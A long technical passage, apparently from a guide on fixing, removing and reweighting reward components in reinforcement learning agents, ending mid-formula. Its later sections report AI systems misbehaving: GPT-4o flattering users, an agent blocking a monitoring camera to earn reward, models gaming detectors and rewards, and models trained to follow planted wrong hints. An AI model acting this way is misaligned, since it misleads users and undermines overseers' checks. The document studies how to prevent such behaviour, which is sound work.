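The engineer can keep the faulty output's weights or reset them to small random values. A reset output predicts roughly zero everywhere, so its initial error is about as large as the true value, while a kept output starts with its old error. For the ramp, the old error is 5 and the true value is −6, so the two options start out about equally bad. For the corridor, the old estimate is already right. Keeping the weights is therefore slightly better in this example. A reset makes sense when the old estimates are further from the true values than zero is.

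In SAC-D, the engineer has to reset the component's output in both critics and in both of their slowly updated copies. If the copies keep the old values, those values go straight back into the training targets.

Another choice is whether to train only the output layer or the shared layers as well. The output layer has separate weights for each component, so training only the faulty component's weights leaves the other estimates unchanged. In a critic with 256 units in its last hidden layer, that means fitting 256 weights and a bias, which takes little data. But the output layer can use only what the hidden layers already compute. If they don't distinguish a crowded loading bay from an empty one, no output weights can assign them different collision values.

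Training the shared layers removes this limit but can make the other estimates less accurate. The engineer then has to keep training every output, either on its own rewards or on its earlier predictions, to keep it from drifting. CAGrad can help when the gradients from different outputs conflict.

A separate small network for the faulty component avoids the conflict but needs some extra computing. It also lets each component have its own inputs. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent collects five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. They gave each location its own value output. Performance improved when each output received only the agent's position and whether its location held a fruit. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on the total reward did worse with the same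 restricted connections than without them.

An engineer can test with little compute whether the shared layers are the problem by fitting the output layer alone and a separate network on the same data. The existing features are good enough if both reach the same low error on new episodes, but not if the separate network does much better. If both do badly, the inputs probably lack information needed to predict the value.

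### Fitting until the predictions match the returns

The output can learn from complete returns or from one-step targets. Complete returns, the discounted sums $G_{i,t}$ from the diagnosis, contain no errors from the critic, but they vary a lot by chance. They must also come from episodes of the frozen policy, because the returns in an old buffer depend on what older policies did next.

SAC-D normally uses one-step targets, which can be computed from old transitions because the frozen policy supplies the next action. But these targets include the critic's own estimate for the next state, so they also include the error in that estimate. If the output is wrong by the same amount $e$ in every state, its targets are wrong by $\gamma e$. At $\gamma=0.99$, fitting the targets perfectly removes only 1 percent of the error, and halving it takes 69 rounds of fitting and recalculating targets. MacGlashan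 and colleagues moved their slow copies 0.5 percent of the way toward the trained critics at each update. At that rate, halving a uniform error takes about 14,000 updates even if the trained critics fit their targets perfectly. The error shrinks faster when episodes end, because the value after the end is known to be zero.

The training loss can't reveal this kind of error. It compares a prediction that is wrong by $e$ with a target that is wrong by $0.99e$, so it is small long before the estimate is correct. A better check is to repeat the comparison with complete returns, on episodes not used for fitting. It helps to use both the root mean square error, which measures how far off the predictions are, and the correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall with the returns. The sample should include the actions whose ranking might change and the states just before a failure.

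### Landing predictions in Lunar Lander

The best documented case is the landing reward in Lunar Lander. MacGlashan and colleagues' agent landed successfully, and its component predictions mostly matched the returns. But near the end of each episode, every prediction went flat. This was correct for most components, because nothing more was going to happen, but wrong for the landing component, because its reward was still to come.

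The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait. The true value rises as the reward gets closer, for example from 67 to 100 percent of the reward over a 40-step wait with $\gamma=0.99$. A network that receives the same input at every step must always give the same output, so it can at best predict an average.

The researchers added an input that measures how long the lander has been at rest. This input is the number of steps since the horizontal, vertical and rotational speeds all fell below 0.001, divided by 40. They then recorded 2,000 flights by a policy trained without this input, with its exploration switched on. They trained two new models on these flights to predict only the landing return, one with the old inputs and one that also had the extra input. Both models learned from complete returns for 100 passes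 through the data. Some flights ran out of time before landing or crashing, which may have made their returns inaccurate.

The test used 200 further flights that all ended in a successful landing, and only the last 25 steps of each.

| Inputs | Root mean square error | Correlation with returns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time at rest | 1.05 | 0.996 |

The entries are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. Both models were new and were trained the same way, so the improvement came from the added input. Retraining only the landing output on the original inputs would have resulted in the 5.61.

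The test flights all landed, so the result doesn't show whether the new model also predicts correctly when the lander is at rest but the episode ends without a landing reward. The experiment is good evidence for the diagnosis and the fitting step, but MacGlashan and colleagues didn't put the new model back into the agent and continue training, so it doesn't show what would happen to the policy.

### Restricting the sign of the crash estimate

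Sometimes the engineer knows something about the correct value in advance, such as its sign. To stop the crash predictions from turning positive, which tended to happen once the agent had learned to land, MacGlashan and colleagues built the limit into training in two ways. They cut off the target at zero,

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\ r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big),$$

and they added a loss of $\tfrac12 Q_{\text{crash}}(s,a)$ whenever the prediction itself was positive. The first change stops an impossible estimate for the next state from entering the target. The second pushes existing positive predictions back down. For rewards that can't be negative, such as the landing reward, the same method works with the signs reversed.

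The predictions then stayed negative and were easier to read, but the agent learned its policy no better than before. One plausible reason is that small errors around zero affect all actions about equally, so they rarely change which one the agent chooses. The researchers had also reduced the replay buffer from a million transitions to 20,000 for this experiment, because the fault was most pronounced with the smaller buffer.

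A sign limit would not have caught the delivery robot's fault, because its collision estimate of −1 has the right sign but is far from −6. If the engineer knows a tighter bound, such as the largest penalty a single run can incur, the same cut-off can enforce it too.

### Why the other components have to learn again

When the fitting is finished and the policy is still frozen, all three of the delivery robot's outputs estimate values for the same policy, the one that takes the ramp. This is a good time to unfreeze the policy. By the policy improvement theorem, if the values are exact, choosing the action with the highest total in each state gives a policy at least as good as the old one in every state. In state $s$, the robot now takes the corridor.

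But the estimates for earlier states are still based on the ramp. Suppose the robot is one step away from $s$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward for that step. Each component's value is then 0.9 times its value for the action the robot takes in $s$.

| What the outputs describe | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: the old policy | 9 | −1.8 | −5.4 | 1.8 |
| Collision: the new policy; others: the old | 9 | −1.8 | −0.45 | 6.75 |
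| All: the new policy | 6.3 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 4.95 |

The true value is now 4.95. The old total of 1.8 was correct for the old policy but is too low for the new one. If the robot relied on it, it would choose another route worth 3 over heading for $s$ and lose 1.95. If the engineer releases the policy but keeps training only the collision output, the total becomes 6.75. This total combines the fast delivery through the loading bay with the low collision risk of the corridor, which no policy can achieve. The robot would then head for $s$ even if another route were worth 6, and lose 1.05.

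It is therefore safer to start with outputs that all describe the old policy, but the engineer can't leave them like that for long. Like any underestimate, the low estimate for $s$ can last because the robot stops visiting $s$. After the engineer releases the policy, all the outputs need to resume learning, and the robot needs to explore enough to revisit the states that now look worse than they are.

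How much retraining the other value functions need depends on how many choices the repair changes. If the corrected collision value had been −2 instead of −6, the ramp would still have had the higher total, 6 to 5.5, and the delivery and battery estimates would all have remained correct. Before releasing the policy, the engineer can compute the old and new totals for a sample of stored states and count how often the best action differs. If it rarely differs, the other value functions need little retraining, unless the changed choices lie on a route the agent uses all the time.

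If no further training is possible, the engineer can stop after the first improvement. The robot then chooses actions by the corrected totals, but all its outputs still describe the old policy. It takes the corridor in $s$ but misses some opportunities in earlier states. It does no worse than before if the estimates are accurate.

### Components that each assume their own best policy

When the shared policy changes, the other outputs go out of date because they all estimate that policy's value. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture of van Seijen and colleagues, each output instead estimates the value of the best policy for its own component, so its training target doesn't depend on the others. An engineer can therefore retrain the collision output without affecting the delivery output's accuracy.

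The code for the two designs is nearly the same. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares their targets and shows that the next action maximises $Q_i(s',a)$ when each component has its own policy and $\sum_i Q_i(s',a)$ when the components share one.

Separate policies give wrong totals, as they did for the cleaning robot. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to the order of two operations. The correct target takes the maximum of a sum, and separate components take a sum of maxima, which is never smaller:

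$$\sum_i w_i\max_{a}Q_i(s',a)\ \ge\ \max_{a}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s',a).$$

(The weights are positive here, and a penalty is a component with negative rewards.) One step before $s$, the delivery component would assume that the robot will take the ramp, while the battery and collision components would assume that it will take the corridor. The total is $0.9\,(10-1-0.5)=7.65$, far above the true 4.95. The total was also 7.65 before the repair, because the collision output already assumed the corridor. The repair corrects the choice in $s$, but the isolation that makes the outputs easy to retrain also keeps the correction from reaching the states before it.

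Overestimates of this kind can stop an agent altogether. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can reach one of two goals, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, or stay where it is. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Staying has a total value of $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$, because each component's value is computed as if the agent will go to that component's goal on the next step. With two rewards of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, staying appears to be worth 1.8 and going to a goal 1, so the agent stays forever. The researchers call such a state an attractor. Random moves don't solve the problem, because the agent can wander through a group of such states without ever choosing a goal.

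They proved that attractors can't occur if every action is reversible, no reward is negative and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, that limit is one third, which gives a horizon of 1.5 steps. They also found that attractors can't occur if doing nothing is never better for any component than the worst available action. Scheduling tasks can meet this condition, but navigation tasks don't, because moving toward one goal can mean moving away from another.

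Separate policies can still be useful because their values are often easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on the exact values for a small fruit-collecting task, using only 1,000 examples. The values of the true optimum would have led to better play if the network had learned them perfectly. With so little data, however, the network played better when trained on the values that assume separate policies, and better still when it learned them as separate outputs.

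### Components that share a policy

Russell and Zimdars avoided the wrong totals with Sarsa updates, which use the whole agent's next action. Laroche and colleagues proved that sharing a policy in this way leads to the optimum if every component sees the full state. A component with restricted inputs has no such guarantee, because those inputs don't always determine what the agent will do next. For example, if a collision output receives only the positions of obstacles, it has no information about a low battery that is about to send the robot to its charger. Restricting inputs, which helped in the fruit task, is therefore riskier with Sarsa updates.

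The researchers compared the designs in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits worth 1 point each and two randomly moving ghosts that take away 10 points per touch. Each fruit had its own component with restricted inputs. With separate policies and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With $\gamma=0.4$, it played almost perfectly. Components that shared a policy also played almost perfectly at $\gamma=0.9$, though without the guarantee and with some trouble collecting the last fruits. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the shared policy did better than separate policies even when its noise had 100 times the variance. At low $\gamma$, the value of a distant fruit is too small to distinguish from the noise.

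Recent robot agents mostly use the version with a shared policy. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on two-legged walking, starts from the Hybrid Reward Architecture and replaces each output's own best action with the shared policy's action. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses proximal policy optimization with a separate value branch for each reward component and adds up the resulting policy gradients. Repairing one branch of such an agent will probably require retraining the others.

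Component values can also add up to the total and stay up to date if they all describe one policy that never changes. Van Seijen and colleagues used a policy that moves at random, though the agent itself picks the action with the highest total value. In Ms. Pac-Man, with extra knowledge built in about the objects in the maze, their agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player. But the values assume that the agent will move randomly from the next step on, which makes dangers look worse than they are. Such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, and in Pac-Boy it rarely collected all the fruits. In Ms. Pac-Man, the danger from ghosts outweighed the last few pellets until the researchers rescaled the values.

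### Later tests of modular agents

The closest published test of a fault in one component comes from research on how animals balance their needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that must keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near a set value of 5 by moving around a grid. They compared a version that summed the values from a separate Q-network for each need with a version that used a single network trained on a combined reward. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total.

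Halfway through the 30,000 training steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the levels at 20, a value the networks had never received, so that it no longer produced reward. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. Each module received all four levels, so shielding from the unfamiliar input can't explain the difference. The modular agent also needed almost no deliberate exploration. The researchers suggest this is because when one need determines the action, the networks for the other needs are exposed to situations that their own preferred actions would not have led to.

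The modules were apparently trained by ordinary Q-learning, each using its own best next action, so attractors could have been a problem. But the researchers used $\gamma=0.5$, which had worked best for the single network. In the example with two equal goals, this is exactly the value at which staying stops being attractive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks that need a longer horizon.

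*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up study in several environments, also found that modular agents coped well with changes, even as the number of needs grew. It attributes this partly to the modules' built-in exploration. The agents in these experiments could act and learn freely after the change. An agent with a frozen policy explores only as much as that policy allows, so the engineer can't count on the same robustness until the policy is unfrozen.

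## Removing or reweighting a reward component

A component's value estimate can be accurate even when the component rewards the wrong behaviour. The engineer can then lower the component's weight, or set it to zero to remove the component. Either change is quick, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from the old reward.

### What a weight of zero changes at once

If the critic has one output per reward component, setting component $i$'s weight to zero immediately reduces the composite Q-function to $Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}$, the weighted sum of the other components. When the component Q-functions are exact, this sum is the old policy's true value under the reduced reward, so the remaining outputs don't need retraining yet. An agent with a separate actor behaves as before until training resumes.

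If a single critic estimates the value of the total reward, the engineer has to either train a separate critic for the unwanted component and subtract its estimates, or let the old critic relearn its estimates under the new reward. The engineer has to recalculate any total rewards stored in the replay buffer before training resumes.

By the policy improvement theorem, acting greedily on the remaining sum can't do worse than the old policy. To see why, let $\pi'$ take the action with the highest $Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}$ in every state, and let $r$ and $V$ refer to the reduced reward. Then

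$$V^{\pi}(s)\le Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}(s',\pi'(s'))\big]\le\dots\le V^{\pi'}(s).$$

The first inequality holds because the best action is worth at least as much as the average of the old policy's actions. Repeating the step for $s'$ and every later state replaces the old policy with the new one along the whole path. The new policy $\pi'$ may well do worse under the original reward, since it was chosen without the removed component.

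The guarantee is weaker when the values are estimated. If the remaining sum is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, the new policy can, in the worst case, fall short of the old one by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Removing an output can also increase $\varepsilon$ if its error had been cancelling another's. The engineer should therefore compare the remaining sum with actual returns before the agent acts on it.

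A component can also drop to zero by accident. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on training a language model to reason in a language with little training data, describes a pilot run in which one reward component never received the instruction it was supposed to check. The code scored the component at zero without raising an error, so the run did not test the intended reward. The training program now will not start if the data for that component contains no instructions. Logging the average and spread of every component during training would also reveal this fault.

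### When one round of improvement is not enough

Suppose an agent starts in state $s$. Action L ends the episode with a main reward of 4. Action R leads to state $t$, where action x ends the episode with a main reward of 6, and action y ends it with a main reward of 3 and a bonus of 5. There is no discounting. The agent has learned to take R and then y, for a total of 8. An engineer then decides the bonus was a mistake and sets its weight to zero.

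| State and action | Main | Bonus | Old total | Bonus removed | Evaluated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, L | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $s$, R | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| $t$, x | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $t$, y | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The old policy now earns 3. A greedy agent takes L in $s$, because L's value of 4 is higher than R's value of 3, and would take x if it ever reached $t$. It earns 4, which is an improvement but still below the optimum of 6. The value of 3 for R was correct for a policy that went on to choose y, but became outdated when the agent switched to x. A second round of evaluation raises R to 6, and the next greedy step finds the best policy.

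The second round needs data about R. An off-policy agent can get this data from old transitions in its replay buffer. An on-policy agent that now always takes L collects no data about R, so it stays at 4 unless it explores.

An actor that changes in small steps may avoid the detour. If it takes x in $t$ with probability $p$, R is worth $3+3p$, which exceeds L's value of 4 once $p$ is above one third. At first, x is worth 3 more than y, while L is worth only 1 more than R, so the actor may well learn to take x before it stops choosing R.

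Lowering the weight in stages also works here. At a bonus weight of 0.5, y is worth 5.5, which is less than x but more than L, so the greedy agent takes R and then x. If the engineer evaluates this policy and only then sets the weight to zero, the agent stays at the optimum. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same effect. Above 0.6 the agent still prefers y, so a modest cut in a weight can leave the behaviour unchanged. These thresholds are specific to this example, and in a real task the engineer has to find them by trial and error.

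### Removing potential-based shaping

For one kind of component, removal leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping terms of the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, for example a higher one closer to the goal. They proved that adding such a term doesn't change which policies are optimal, so removing it doesn't either.

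*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent has no control over $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the state it starts in. The other term, the discounted potential of the latest state, goes to zero in a task that never ends, provided $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded. If episodes end, every final state needs a potential of zero, or the agent will earn extra reward for finishing in a state with a high potential.

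Under these conditions, the shaping term's component Q-function is $-\Phi(s)$ for every policy and every action. The critic's values are therefore too low by $\Phi(s)$ for the unshaped task, and adding the potential back corrects them:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)+\Phi(s).$$

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states this relation for optimal Q-functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that soft Q-functions, which include an entropy bonus like the one in soft actor-critic, shift by the same amount.

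If the critic has a separate output for the shaping term, setting that output's weight to zero makes the correction automatically, since dropping $-\Phi(s)$ is the same as adding $\Phi(s)$. With a single critic, the engineer has to add the potential explicitly. Otherwise, the critic's training target contains its old value for the next state, which is too low by $\Phi(s')$. Suppose one action leads to a state with potential 10 and another to a state with potential 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first round of updates undervalues the first action by 9 and values the second correctly. Until the critic relearns the states' values, the agent avoids the states that the shaping had steered it toward.

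The correction also works in the middle of training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, so their tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. They also behave identically if they choose actions based on the differences between Q-values, as nearly all such agents do. An engineer can therefore add $\Phi(s)$ to the shaped agent's table partway through training, switch off the shaping, and get the same agent as if the potential had only been used to initialize the Q-values.

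The same algebra applies to a neural critic if the engineer adds $\Phi(s)$ as a fixed function to its output and to the outputs of its slowly updated copies. Every later update is then the same as if the shaping had stayed on, so the only benefits are simpler reward code and values that are easier to read.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, an engineer can't be sure that a shaping term without this form leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every step toward its dock and loses nothing for steps away can collect reward forever by moving back and forth. If the engineer removes that term, the best policy changes, so the robot needs retraining.

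A reward term called "shaping" may not have the safe, potential-based form. A true potential-based term has zero influence on the agent's choices because $-\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action. However, MacGlashan and colleagues measured a large influence from Lunar Lander's shaping terms, so either those terms don't meet the conditions or the critic's estimates of them were wrong.

If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the correction differs between actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* shows that the agent must then choose the action with the highest $Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$. Deleting the potential after training and using the shaped values alone can change the policy.

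### Changing a weight during training

Another option is to fade the shaping out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that reduces the shaping to zero by the end of training, so the final stage uses only the task's own reward. It is still unclear how fast an engineer can safely change a reward. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or related guidance during training, and lists the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

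Component critics make such schedules easier, because a single critic has to learn a new target after every change of weight.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the penalty for falling had kept new agents from exploring. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a schedule that started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it toward its normal value of 1, which it nearly reached after a million gradient steps.

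Over ten trials, the schedule significantly increased average forward progress during the first 200,000 gradient steps. From early on, the reward for moving forward dominated the agents' decisions, rather than the penalty. Agents with a constant weight eventually learned good policies too, so the schedule's main benefit was faster learning.

The published formula for the schedule is $w(t)=\tanh(\beta(t-\tau))$ after a warm-up of $\tau=100$ steps, with $\beta=0.0004$. If $t$ counts gradient steps, as the paper defines it, the weight passes 0.96 about 5,000 steps after the warm-up, much sooner than the million steps in the paper's description. A $\beta$ of about $2\times10^{-6}$ would match that description. Plotting the schedule before using it would help catch this mismatch.

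The experiment raised a weight in new agents and kept the component, so it doesn't show what happens when an engineer removes the penalty from an agent that has already learned to stand still. Such an agent's critic predicts about zero forward reward for every action. Removing the penalty would end the advantage of standing still, but the agent would still have to discover walking by exploration.

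### A new feedback signal in GPT-4o

Adding a component can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a language model's main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and a new component scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. The flattering reply now has a total reward half a point higher, so training favours it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered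 users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Removing the ratings from the reward and training further would have taken longer, and the model would still have flattered users at the start of that training.

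In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later post, it was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each change may have played a part. Neither post describes a training run that left out only the user ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from them.

### A reward that favoured goblins

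A year later, OpenAI described a habit that had spread well beyond the conditions in which a component had rewarded it. *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

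Responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin".

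Training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. But as creature words became more common in responses with that instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other.

OpenAI also found that the habit could spread through training data. The company reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin". A model trained on them can pick up the habit even if it is never rewarded for it, and its outputs can then enter the next set of examples.

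OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

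GPT-5.5 is strong evidence that withdrawing the personality wasn't enough, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing the reward, because OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward was active during any of GPT-5.5's training. The post also gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix. Like the posts on GPT-4o, it is a company's account of its own models and lacks the data outsiders would need to check it.

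### Why a habit outlasts its reward

Suppose a model shows a habit with probability $p$, and training adjusts a single number $z$ with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If responses with the habit earn $r_1$ on average and responses without it earn $r_0$, the expected reward changes with $z$ at the rate

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_1-r_0).$$

Training moves $z$ in proportion to this rate. While a component rewards the habit, $r_1-r_0$ is positive and $p$ rises. After the engineer removes the component, only the others contribute to the difference. If those give the same reward with or without the habit, the difference is zero and $p$ stays where it was.

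If the other components slightly disfavour the habit, it fades, but slowly when nearly every response contains it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so the decline starts about 25 times more slowly at $p=0.99$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is used to train many language models, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With 16 responses per group and $p=0.99$, about 85 percent of groups contain the habit in every response and so provide no comparison with responses that lack it.

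A real network has no separate number for each habit, so training on other things can shift $p$ in either direction. Many algorithms also penalise drift from a reference model. This penalty helps remove the habit if the reference model predates it, but preserves the habit if the reference model already has it.

### Experiments on fading habits

In *MONA* (2025), an agent unlearned an exploit in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated task in which an agent can earn extra reward by blocking a camera that monitors it. The agent always cheated at first, but it learned the intended behaviour when trained with MONA, a method that stops rewarding an action for the later gains it makes possible. This result is a counterexample to the view in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that any exploit a model discovers is encoded in its weights and can't be fixed afterwards.

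Retraining the old policy took about as many training steps as learning the intended behaviour from scratch, so it saved no time on this task, though an agent with many other skills would have kept them. The new incentives also favoured the intended behaviour over cheating, which makes this an easier case than removing a habit that doesn't affect the remaining reward.

Wanted habits can also fade without a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model that tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Language consistency stayed stable when the model was rewarded for it, but gradually deteriorated over training when it wasn't. The reward slightly lowered coding performance, so mixing languages may have helped a little with some tasks, which would explain the drift. The researchers left the reward out for the whole run rather than removing it partway, but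 the result suggests that a habit can need its reward to persist.

*DR Tulu* (2025) tests removing a citation reward partway through training a language model that writes research reports. Two runs continued from the same checkpoint at step 650 to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without it. The run without the reward averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks, against 60.6 for the other, and scored higher on three of them. This is good evidence that the model no longer needed the reward for overall performance. The averages don't show whether it still cited its sources as often.

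In the same project, the reward for correct formatting reached its maximum of 1.0 early and then contributed little, because a component has no effect on a GRPO update when every response in a group earns the same amount from it. The formatting reward may still be worth keeping, because it would correct the model again if the formatting got worse.

A new reward can quickly displace skills learned under the old one. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a language model that learned to extract answers from texts in Indian languages under a reward that a program could check. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 50.4 to 17.7 after 20 steps with a different reward based on another model's judgement. The researchers then trained the model for 20 steps to match the earlier checkpoint's word probabilities, without any task reward. F1 rose to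 47.1, though the answers remained longer than before. An engineer who saves a checkpoint before changing a reward therefore has a way to recover lost behaviour without a full rollback, although the recovery result comes from a single benchmark.

Replaying stored experience can determine whether a habit survives a change in reward. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first learned rules of conduct from humans, then entered an environment that rewarded only completing the task. In one test, a network that kept replaying all its old experience broke the rules with a probability of at most 0.0001, both before and after the change. Without replay, it broke them every time by the end of every run. Replay also preserved rule-breaking. Learners that replayed everything but spent their first 2,000 generations in the task-only environment still broke the rules about 10 percent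 of the time after 20,000 generations with humans.

In the experiment, replay preserved whatever behaviour its training targets favoured. This is a strong reason to recalculate the rewards stored in an agent's replay buffer when removing a reward component. Old transitions with their old rewards would keep reinforcing the behaviour that component encouraged. With corrected rewards, the same transitions can help the agent unlearn it.

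A behavior that has nearly disappeared can also return. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models to follow planted hints toward wrong answers. They then suppressed the behavior in several ways and continued training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The figures below cover the questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly without a hint, and show the share on which it switched to the planted wrong answer.

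| Method of suppression | After suppression | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The rate was 70.3 percent before suppression, so most of the improvement lasted. Even after the rebound, the model was less easily misled than the original, which had a rate of 26.1 percent before He and colleagues taught it the habit.

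PEARL, the researchers' variant of GRPO, starts some responses partway through a recorded bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. Ordinary GRPO rarely samples such beginnings once the habit is uncommon, so the model gets little training in correcting them.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the habit rebounded much less after supervised fine-tuning, from 3.9 to 4.5 percent. GRPO had not suppressed the habit at all in this model, leaving it at 74.8 percent, but the unrelated training then reduced it to 5.2 percent. Further training can therefore weaken a habit as well as revive it. He and colleagues installed the habit with examples, not with a reward, so habits learned from a faulty reward component may behave differently. Their result is still a good reason to measure a habit again after later training.

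### Penalties and gates

Sometimes the engineer can't remove the faulty part of the reward because it is part of a larger learned model. A preference reward model, for example, is a single network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It has no separate weight for favoring certain words. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models on such rewards for creative writing and clinical counselling. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay".

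Their method adds components that counteract these habits. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 responses and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every response and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. In counselling, rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. Late in training, the counselling model's responses also scored better on an outside benchmark, averaging 3.84 against 3.39 with the reward model alone.

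Penalising a behaviour leaves in place the reward that encouraged it, so the agent can find another way to earn that reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies tasks in which a detector catches some forms of cheating but not others. Penalising the detected cases led the models to cheat at a high rate in ways the detector missed. Removing the component that rewards the behaviour is safer when the engineer can do so.

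*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, raises a similar objection to changing weights. In one of its runs, the reward added points for good reasoning behaviour to points for a correct answer. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell, because the model could earn the behaviour points without answering correctly. The guide argues that new weights only move this kind of exploit elsewhere, which is too strong as a general rule. A low enough weight can remove the incentive for an exploit, as it did for the bonus on y. But when the reward has several such terms, lowering the weight of one can leave another as the easiest source of points.

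The guide's solution is a gate, which awards behaviour points only when the answer is correct. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the score for behaviour $i$, a simple version of the gated reward is

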